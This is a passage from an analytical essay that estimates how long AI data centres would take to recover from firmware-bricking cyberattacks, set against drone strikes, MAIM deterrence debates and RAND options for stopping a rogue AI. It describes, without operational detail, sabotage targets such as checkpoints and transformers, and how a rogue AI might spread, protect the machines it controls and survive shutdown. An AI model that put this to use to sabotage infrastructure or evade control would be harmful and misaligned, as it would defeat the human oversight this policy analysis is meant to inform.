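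The share of servers that need new boards is harder to estimate, and it could be far from 5%. If a technician can reload every server's firmware, the share is zero and the loss is 8.4 million GPU-hours. If all 3,750 servers need boards, the loss is 131 million GPU-hours. An operator can narrow this range before any attack by corrupting the firmware on a spare server and trying to restore it. The test would also measure the hours of work.

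The example leaves out the time before repairs begin. An operator who finds one bricked server may suspect that others contain the same malicious firmware. If the operator closed the whole site for three days to check, and made no repairs in the meantime, it would lose another 7.2 million GPU-hours, nearly as many as during the manual repairs.

The estimate also treats every GPU as equally useful on its own. In a large training run, some healthy servers may sit idle until the operator rearranges the job around the disabled ones. An AI project could therefore lose more than the computing power of the disabled servers.

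### How this compares with ordinary failures

Large AI clusters often lose machines. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 GPUs. The job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours, and Meta traced about 78% of these stoppages to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Even so, the cluster spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and staff had to do significant manual work only three times.

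At the same rate, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 47 unexpected stoppages a day. If each involved one server, the imaginary attack would equal about 80 days of these stoppages in one night. But a bricked server is much more serious than many of Meta's stoppages, which needed only a restart or a replacement from the pool of working machines.

Operators have since become better at handling failures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of its time on productive training. If the imaginary site did as well, it would lose about 2.2 million GPU-hours a month to ordinary interruptions, and the attack would cause nearly four months' worth of such losses at once. A job on 100,000 GPUs would probably do worse than 97%, because failures are more frequent with more machines.

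An operator that sees 47 ordinary stoppages a day might not notice 20 bricked servers from the count alone, but would be more likely to notice that they all had the same firmware.

### Checkpoints

A training run survives ordinary failures because the operator regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model and everything else needed to resume training. After a crash, the run restarts from the latest checkpoint and loses only the work done since.

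Saving a checkpoint takes time, so operators must choose how often to do it. A standard approximation for the best interval is √(2CM), where C is the time needed to save a checkpoint and M is the average time between failures. If saving takes one minute and the run fails every 30 minutes, the best interval is about eight minutes. A sudden attack would then destroy at most eight minutes of work across 100,000 GPUs, or about 13,000 GPU-hours, which is trivial compared with the time lost to repairs.

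The loss is much larger if the attacker also erases every copy of the checkpoints. Sixty days into a run, 100,000 GPUs have done 144 million GPU-hours of work. Losing that work would be about ten times the loss from the bricked servers in the worked example, although wiping a disk is only step 2 damage. Copying one checkpoint a day to storage that the cluster cannot alter would reduce the loss to a day's work, or 2.4 million GPU-hours.

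### Spares and lead times

Spare boards can remove most of the six-month delay. An operator with 188 suitable boards in stock could return the worst-damaged servers to use within days of a technician reaching them. The BMC and the host's start-up firmware are often on different boards from the expensive one that holds the GPUs, so the right board to stock may be a cheaper one.

Spare servers that are already running are useful against ordinary failures but less reliable after an attack. If the imaginary site had the 5 to 20% of extra GPUs that the 2025 study of Delta projected for larger systems, it would have 625 to 2,500 spare servers, fewer than the attack disables even at the high end. The attack may also disable the spares if they have the same firmware and are on the same management network.

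Without spares, recovery time depends on how quickly the supplier can deliver replacements. The wait for accelerators can change quickly. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that the wait for NVIDIA's H100 fell from between eight and eleven months in late 2023 to three or four months in early 2024. The assessor needs the delivery terms in the operator's own contract. An industry average for 2026 would not help much, because the largest customers reserve supplies far in advance and others wait behind them. Older accelerators may no longer be in production.

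Transformers usually take longer to replace. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* puts the lead time at more than two years in one passage and more than four in another, citing sources from 2023 and 2024. It also reports that the United States has only two factories able to make the large units that defence-critical data centres need. Even over two years, the 25,000 GPUs behind a 50-megawatt transformer would lose 438 million GPU-hours if they had no other power supply and were not moved, about 30 times the total in the worked example.

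The wait for cooling equipment depends on its size and design. A technician may be able to replace a pump with a spare from the storeroom the same day, but manufacturers usually build large chillers to order. Harris and Harris say that many critical data-centre components are on "multi-year back-order", but they do not give a separate figure for cooling. A dated quotation from the supplier is a better input to the estimate than a general claim of this kind.

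The conflict that led to the attack could also lengthen lead times. Harris and Harris expect China to delay exports of generators, transformers and other parts to American AI companies if China needs them for its own projects. An American operator planning for sabotage by China should therefore not assume Chinese suppliers will deliver as fast as usual.

### The claim that $20,000 could stop a $2 billion data centre

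Harris and Harris also make a much more alarming estimate, that $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of action for more than six months. They base this on a visit to an AI data centre in November 2024 with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. One operator judged that a strike could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. When asked how long the facility would take to come back online, the site's security lead answered, "A year? Six months at least."

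Harris and Harris put the attack in their section on physical security and call it a "strike", so their claim is not evidence that malware could do the same thing. Perrigo's article in TIME, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, brought the claim to a wider audience and gave the cost as "as little as $20,000". He described the visiting team as specialists in cyberespionage, so a reader could easily assume that the attack was a cyberattack.

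The published cost is one operator's estimate, which assumes that the attacker already has the necessary parts. The recovery time is one person's spoken answer, although he knew the site and was responsible for protecting it. Harris and Harris also report that, according to one of the operators, simple, cheap additions could block the lowest-cost versions of the attack.

Only people who have seen the full report can check the rest, because Harris and Harris redacted the component and the method at their sources' request. Other readers cannot tell whether the site had a spare, whether another part could take over, or whether anyone had tested the attack. Perrigo reports that the Harrises also learned of a real attempt against an unnamed component at a similar data centre, which would have closed the facility for months if it had worked. This account makes the general danger more believable,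 but the public can't check it either.

Given the lead times for data-centre equipment, losing some components could plausibly close a site for six months, but this does not confirm the estimate for the component in question. The $2 billion is the value of the facility, not of the damage. If such a site has a useful life of five years, closing it for six months wastes about a tenth of its value, or $200 million, which is still 10,000 times the supposed cost of the attack.

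An assessor can include the claim as a separate scenario without relying on it. If the imaginary site with 100,000 GPUs closed completely for 26 weeks, it would lose about 437 million GPU-hours. The assessor should then ask the site's engineers which single failure could cause such a closure and how long they would need to recover.

### Recovery after the drone strikes of 2026

Drone strikes on data centres in 2026 provide real recovery times to compare with these estimates. They show what can happen when an operator loses a whole site, but not how many servers malware could disable.

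In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, water damage from firefighting and loss of power. It estimated that restoring power and connectivity would take "at least a day", according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities* reports that nearly 60 AWS services went down and that AWS advised customers to move their work elsewhere because the outage could be prolonged.

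Recovery took far longer than a day. In April, AWS lost a second availability zone in Bahrain, which took the whole region offline. An availability zone is a group of one or more data centres that AWS keeps separate from other zones so that a single failure will not stop them all. On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones.

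AWS was also still replacing damaged infrastructure in the UAE and promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Some of this delay may be due to the war, since a company has little reason to rush new equipment into a place where drones may strike again. The damage in Bahrain spread across several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand. An estimate of loss should therefore not treat two parts of a site, or two sites, as separate when the same attack could affect both.

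Most customers had moved out of Bahrain before the region went offline, and many others resumed work from backups. The Indian newspaper Mint distinguishes restoring a service from recovering the information it contained. Restoring the damaged hardware is a third kind of recovery, because a customer can be working again on servers in another country while the original building is still in ruins.

Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, recovered faster after Ukrainian drones hit three of its data centres between 8 and 11 October. The sites in Sasovo and Vladimir stopped completely, and the one in Kaluga lost several modules, according to Interfax's *"Яндекс" восстановил все сервисы после атак на дата-центры*. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* reports that Sasovo alone held tens of thousands of servers.

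By 29 October, 18 days after the last strike, the key functions of all Yandex's services were working again. Yandex's quarterly results, *Яндекс объявляет финансовые результаты за III квартал 2026 года* (2026), add that Yandex was still assessing the damage and had not restored every feature. The company had invested in reserve capacity and bought equipment before the strikes. This probably helped a great deal, because replacement equipment could take up to half a year to arrive, according to Radio Svoboda's *Восстановление дата-центров "Яндекса" после атак займёт месяцы*.

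Yandex had recovered 97.16% of customers' data in its cloud service by 10 November, according to Prime's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ более чем к 97% данных в Yandex Cloud* (2026). The company said the rest was lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. Yandex now switches backups on by default for new virtual machines. On 2 December, Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reported that the company had restored access to 99.99% of the files in Disk, its file-storage service.

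It is less clear whether Yandex's accelerators survived. Two of the damaged sites housed its three supercomputers, which use NVIDIA A100 GPUs and train AI models. Tom's Hardware judged from the size of the fire at Sasovo that the two machines there had probably not survived. *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (UA.News, 2026) cited an investigation by the outlet T-invariant and claimed that soot had entered the servers through their outside-air cooling system, that cleaning them could take up to six months, and that replacing damaged A100s under sanctions would take years.

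Yandex then announced on 26 October that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it was setting them up at new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). Yandex has an obvious interest in understating the damage, and a Ukrainian outlet may want to exaggerate it. No independent inspection has settled the matter. Even by Yandex's account, the machines were out of service for at least two weeks. Yandex gave no date for restarting them, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026).

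If Yandex's account is right, operators can greatly reduce the loss from damaged buildings or power equipment by moving their accelerators. If a transformer would take two years to replace, an operator need not leave 25,000 GPUs idle for that long, as long as another site has enough power and cooling. Moving three older supercomputers is easier than moving a large liquid-cooled cluster, because few buildings have room for such a cluster.

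AWS's early estimate of "at least a day" was too low and grew to more than six months, while early reports that Yandex had lost its supercomputers may have overstated the damage. In the first days after an attack, an assessor should therefore give a range and revise it once technicians have examined the machines.

Neither case closely matches the imaginary cyberattack. Fire and water damage buildings, cables and cooling as well as servers, so a site whose servers had only lost their firmware should recover much faster than the AWS sites in the Gulf. Yandex took 18 days to restore its services, but it could use its other data centres, which were still working. The 23 days in the worked example are the time needed to repair the disabled servers themselves, so the similarity between the two figures is a coincidence. A company whose other sites were already infected with the malware might have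 nowhere to move its work.

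## What the estimate means for deterrence and for stopping a rogue AI

How much the damage from a cyberattack matters depends on what the attacker wants. A state may want to deter a rival, a small group may want to stop anyone from building dangerous AI, and a government may want to stop an AI that has already escaped human control. Stopping a data centre for a few weeks might decide a close race between two countries, but it would do little to end AI development altogether.

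### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because each can sabotage the others' projects relatively easily. The sabotage they describe ranges from quietly degrading a training run to launching missiles at data centres. Cyberattack is near the mild end of this range, so a state could begin with it and still threaten something worse.

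Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ranks the possible measures by severity. It assumes that the United States leads in AI and China is the saboteur, though the same reasoning applies to any two rivals. The right-hand column of the table below applies the repair scale to his list.

| Measure, from mildest to most severe | Likely effect on AI hardware |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on training runs and data centres | Mostly steps 1 to 4 |
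| Deniable sabotage, such as paying criminals to cut cables or damage a grid connection | Usually an outage; step 6 if they destroy large equipment |
| Assassinations of AI researchers | None |
| Conventional missile strikes | Steps 5 and 6 at the sites hit |
| Tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure | Step 6 |
| Nuclear explosions high above the United States | Possibly step 6 for the power grid; uncertain for servers |

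Delaney thinks China is far more likely to use the measures at the top of the list than those at the bottom. Governments already treat cyberattacks as a normal part of rivalry, whereas a missile strike on another country's data centre would be extraordinary. States are therefore most likely to use cyberattacks, which are among the measures least likely to destroy accelerators.

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear power can be almost certain that its retaliation would devastate the attacker, but a saboteur can't be nearly as certain of stopping an AI project, which might rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere or work underground. A saboteur also has no obvious moment to act, because a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.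 Finally, the saboteur has to fear retaliation, and they point out that US nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

Another weakness of cyberattack as a threat is that a rival has to take it largely on trust. If a government showed the rival how it would permanently disable the rival's servers, the rival would fix the flaw, whereas a government can display its missiles without making them less effective.

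Two people defended MAIM in the comments under the article. One, who writes as an author of the original paper, proposed treating thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help as a red line. Such progress would probably take months, giving other states time to notice and disrupt it. The other accepted that nuclear deterrence is much more stable, but argued that states have the military means to cripple any project that needs a huge concentration of computing power. That argument supports missile strikes better than cyberattacks, because a huge data centre is easy to find and hit from the air, but its size does not help an intruder get past a signature check.

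Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the paper's claim that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. That may well be true, but a state can have the motive to sabotage a project and still lack a cyberattack that would work. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, is more dismissive of MAIM, citing it as an example of the hype about AI and deterrence.

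### Repeated outages and lasting destruction

Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it delays American AI development by at least six months. That would be hard to achieve with malware alone. In the worked example, the imaginary site with 100,000 GPUs lost 14.2 million GPU-hours to one attack, which is just under six days of the whole site's work. At that rate, a six-month delay would take about 31 attacks. If the training run could not resume until technicians had finished all the manual repairs, each attack would delay it by about three weeks, and eight or nine attacks would be enough.

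Each attack also makes the next one harder, because the operator will fix the flaw, change the passwords and watch the network more closely. If the attacker still caused a three-week outage every three months, the project would run about 77% of the time, and a six-month training run would take nearly eight months. That delay could matter if the two countries were only weeks apart, but Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States when they wrote.

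An attack that permanently destroyed hardware would cause a longer delay, but perhaps not as long as one would expect. If all 3,750 servers in the example needed new boards and the boards took 26 weeks to arrive, the site would lose about 55 days' work. One attack could cause a six-month delay only if it closed the whole site for that long, for instance by ruining a transformer that had no substitute. An attacker would have to prepare such an attack separately for each data centre, and a company with several sites could move some of the work to the others.

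An attacker may achieve more by targeting the model instead of the hardware. Erasing every checkpoint sixty days into a training run would cost more than destroying 3,750 boards. Delaney also suggests that China could hide malicious behaviour in an American model during training, or claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to trust the model with military work.

Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal a leading American model if it wanted to, which would keep the gap between the countries small. One commenter replied that such a theft would itself be a form of MAIM, since it would reduce the leader's advantage. If so, a country could carry out the mildest successful form of MAIM without sabotage.

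Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China expected this, he sees a 60% chance that it would cause a delay of at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would slow AI development by six months or more. The figures are one researcher's judgement. Delaney treats them as largely independent, though he notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. They also cover every measure in his list, so the chance that cyberattacks alone would work must be lower.

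Good defences against malware weaken MAIM, because a rival can threaten less damage to a server that restores its own firmware. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want data centres to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because a state that can't sabotage a project by cyberattack may turn to missiles. But criminals can also exploit a weakness left open for a rival government. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, and their strategy does not try to restrict the pace of AI progress. An individual operator has little reason to leave its data centre vulnerable, since it will suffer the losses from any attack.

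### "Burn all GPUs"

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), popularized the phrase "burn all GPUs" as an example of a pivotal act, an action drastic enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He imagined a powerful AI building microscopic machines to find and destroy the world's GPUs. He used the example to convey how capable an AI would have to be before its owners could protect the world with it. He said he did not advocate doing this, and that the example slightly overstated what a pivotal act would require.

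According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), Yudkowsky separately called in 2023 for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI. Member governments would be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" from the air if a country outside the agreement broke the moratorium. Destroying one known building under a publicly agreed rule is a far smaller task than finding every GPU.

*Pivotal Acts are easier than Alignment?*, a later forum post, suggests that the original idea may not need such a powerful AI. It proposes that a computer virus like Stuxnet might spread widely and disable all GPUs. An AI able to write the virus might be too limited to design, for example, a biological weapon, so it would be safer to build. Stuxnet is a discouraging model, since it destroyed only part of a single plant.

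An engineer had already raised detailed technical objections to such a virus in a discussion under a post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Critch had suggested that humanity develop ways to destroy hardware in an AI emergency, such as non-nuclear weapons that produce an electromagnetic pulse. Yudkowsky thought this was obviously impossible in practice and said that getting governments to ban dangerous virus research should be much easier.

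One objection was that the malware would be hard to deliver. Many AI projects run on private networks, and some of the most secret may have no connection to the internet. Malware can reach isolated networks, as Stuxnet did, but a virus meant to disable every GPU would have to reach all of them. This objection still holds, even for an attacker with AI's help, as long as well-defended networks remain hard to enter.

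The engineer also saw no good time for the virus to act. If it disabled each GPU on arrival, owners would notice the first failures and disconnect the rest. If it waited for a signal, some machines would never receive one. If it waited until a GPU was working hard, the failures would come at different times and people would discuss them online. Eclypsium's demonstration partly resolves this problem, because altered firmware can wait for a set date without a signal. But a routine update might remove the firmware before that date, and a longer wait gives investigators more time to find it.

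The variety of systems was a third difficulty. The engineer's estimate of hundreds of exploits is too high for an attacker who wants to disable most GPUs, because systems share so much code and so many passwords. Variety is still a serious obstacle to disabling all AI hardware, because the last few per cent may include Google's TPUs, Chinese accelerators and military machines, each of which might need separate research.

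The engineer's main doubt, whether software could break a GPU at all, is still reasonable for data-centre accelerators. But the engineer was too quick to dismiss anything short of physical damage as a "minor speed bump". If an attack bricked all 12,500 servers at the imaginary site, 40 technicians would need 78 days to repair them by hand. After a worldwide attack, every owner would be looking for technicians at the same time.

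The hardest problem for an attacker is that owners could rebuild with spare parts and newly made GPUs. They would install corrected firmware on the new machines, so the same virus would not work twice. A pivotal act has to prevent others from building dangerous AI for years, so a virus that people can recover from in months would not be enough.

An attack that disabled most of the world's GPUs could make matters worse. The projects with the best security would keep their machines while their competitors lost theirs, and those projects would not necessarily be careful about the AI they build. An AI able to carry out such an attack would also probably not be limited enough to be safe. It would need to break into thousands of organisations and defeat many kinds of firmware, and those abilities are dangerous even if it knows no biology.

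### Stopping an AI that has escaped control

Disabling hardware might seem more reasonable if a rogue AI were already copying itself from computer to computer. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three responses to an AI spreading in this way. He considered only measures the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, against an AI that threatened the government's survival or human well-being on a vast scale. He left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

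The most destructive option is to create an electromagnetic pulse by exploding nuclear weapons high above the ground. The fast part of the pulse creates a voltage in anything that conducts electricity. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, an antenna one centimetre long picks up 500 volts, which can destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field about tenfold, so the same antenna inside would pick up 50 volts. Vermeer thinks that large computing facilities may be especially well shielded, and that nobody can know the real effect without setting off a pulse.

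The pulse from one explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds 75% of its peak over only about 100,000. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out so the atmosphere could recover. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the first explosions for the start of a nuclear war.

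Delaney's review includes the contrary claim that a few such explosions would set AI development back by years. Both claims could be right, because a pulse also has a slower part that affects long power lines. A few explosions might wreck much of the electricity grid while leaving most servers intact but without power. That would stop the AI's data centres, but also hospitals and water supplies.

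Vermeer's second option is to shut down the internet so that the AI cannot spread or coordinate its copies. Nine of the twelve organisations that run the internet's central address directory have their headquarters in the United States, so the US government might be able to close it. But many computers keep their own copies of the addresses, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. A capable AI could also store the numerical addresses and manage without the directory. Stopping the companies that carry most long-distance traffic would be more effective, but many of them are outside the United States. Physically disconnecting everything is close to impossible because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet.

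The remaining option is to use other AI against the rogue AI. One type of program would copy itself across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Another would search for the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer considers these more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but still highly speculative. The second type might need so much independence to succeed that people could lose control of it too.

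Vermeer did not assess malware that bricks accelerators, but much of his reasoning applies to it. An AI that had copied itself widely might survive on machines the malware missed, or return from a backup. The AI might also protect the computers it controlled better than ordinary owners protect theirs, in which case the attack would mostly disable other people's machines. Vermeer thinks the main advantage of a program built to hunt a rogue AI could be that its operators can give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI has to find computing power wherever it can. Bricking the world's servers would remove that advantage.

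An AI can usually be stopped without destroying its chips. An owner who still has physical access to the data centre can cut its power, which stops an AI there just as surely, and can turn the machines back on later. Malware is useful only when the owner refuses to act or nobody can reach the building. Even then, a government could cut the site's electricity supply, unless the site generates its own.

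Destroying machines also destroys evidence. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security before recommending a response. Real officials would want to know where the AI was running and what it had done, and investigators could learn much less from a server whose firmware and disks had been erased.

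Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not stop an AI that has spread around the world, so prevention matters most. He also wants governments to agree on plans beforehand, so that in a crisis many countries could switch off or disconnect their own machines and nobody would have to attack everyone's hardware at once.

### How much time a successful attack would buy

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how much longer the United States or China would take to build superintelligence if an attack destroyed most of its AI hardware. The model, whose author Delaney mentored, covers physical strikes but not how an attacker would cause the same destruction with software.

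The model tracks effective computing power, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computation, effective computing power doubles without any new chips. The estimate combines forecasts of hardware growth with a model of how computing power speeds up research on algorithms. It measures how much later a country would reach the level needed for superintelligence if it lost part of its hardware. It assumes that the country keeps racing after the strike and pays whatever it costs to rebuild on schedule.

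| Strike | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Destroy 50 to 90% of existing computing power | Very little delay |
| Destroy the chip factories only | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the strike comes early |
| Destroy both | Peak delay not much longer, but later strikes remain effective |
| Destroy both, then 90% of new computing power every month | The longest delays |

In all of these cases, a strike in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of no more than three years. For strikes at any date, the author suggests assuming a delay of roughly one to five years.

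Destroying existing machines achieves so little because computing power is growing rapidly. Suppose a country's computing power triples every year and an attack destroys 90% of it. If the country's factories and suppliers keep to their schedule, it will regain its pre-attack level in about seven months. After two years, it will have 90% of the computing power it would have had without the attack.

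Pooling the surviving machines reduces the delay further. In the model, the government gives 90% of what is left to the leading AI company, which uses all of it for research. This almost cancels the effect of destroying both data centres and factories. After a smaller strike, the company can end up with more computing power than it would have had without the strike.

A simple example shows how that is possible. Suppose the leading company has 20% of the country's computing power and spends 37% of its share on serving customers, which is the model's starting assumption. That leaves 12.6% of the national total for research. If a strike destroys 80% of the country's machines and the company receives 90% of the remainder, it has 18% of the original total. The strike would have to destroy more than 86% to leave the company with less for research than before. In practice the gain would be smaller,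 because machines of different types in scattered buildings can't work together as well as a single cluster.

New accelerators can replace those bricked by a cyberattack just as they replace bombed ones, and the owner can also repair the bricked ones. Malware should therefore cause a shorter delay than missiles that disable the same number of machines. Malware that attacks servers also leaves the chip factories running, whereas the longer delays in the model depend on destroying them. A cyberattack could interrupt a factory too. In the best-known case, in August 2018, a variant of WannaCry stopped production at several plants of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, but TSMC recovered in about three days.

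The longest delays require the attacker to destroy nearly all new machines month after month, which would be especially hard to do with software. The model's author describes cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as mostly "one-shot weapons", since each one exposes a flaw that the victim can fix. After a few serious attacks, the largest companies might also disconnect their most important clusters from outside networks.

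The author estimates that a missile strike would have to hit several dozen sites, many of them deep inside a nuclear-armed country. Malware that exploited a shared flaw might reach many of those sites at once, with less risk of starting a war. It could also slow pooling, because the government would have to check the surviving servers for hidden malicious firmware before connecting them to one another. The model includes neither effect, so it can't show how much delay they would add.

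Even a delay of a year or more might be hard to use well. The author expects a country under attack to move its AI projects into protected sites under military control and to focus on abilities that would defeat the attacker. People who wanted the extra time for safety research or negotiation would then face a more secretive project and a more hostile government. A cyberattack might provoke a weaker reaction than a missile strike, especially if the victim couldn't tell who was responsible. But an attacker who stays anonymous can't easily use the attack to demand that the victim slow down.
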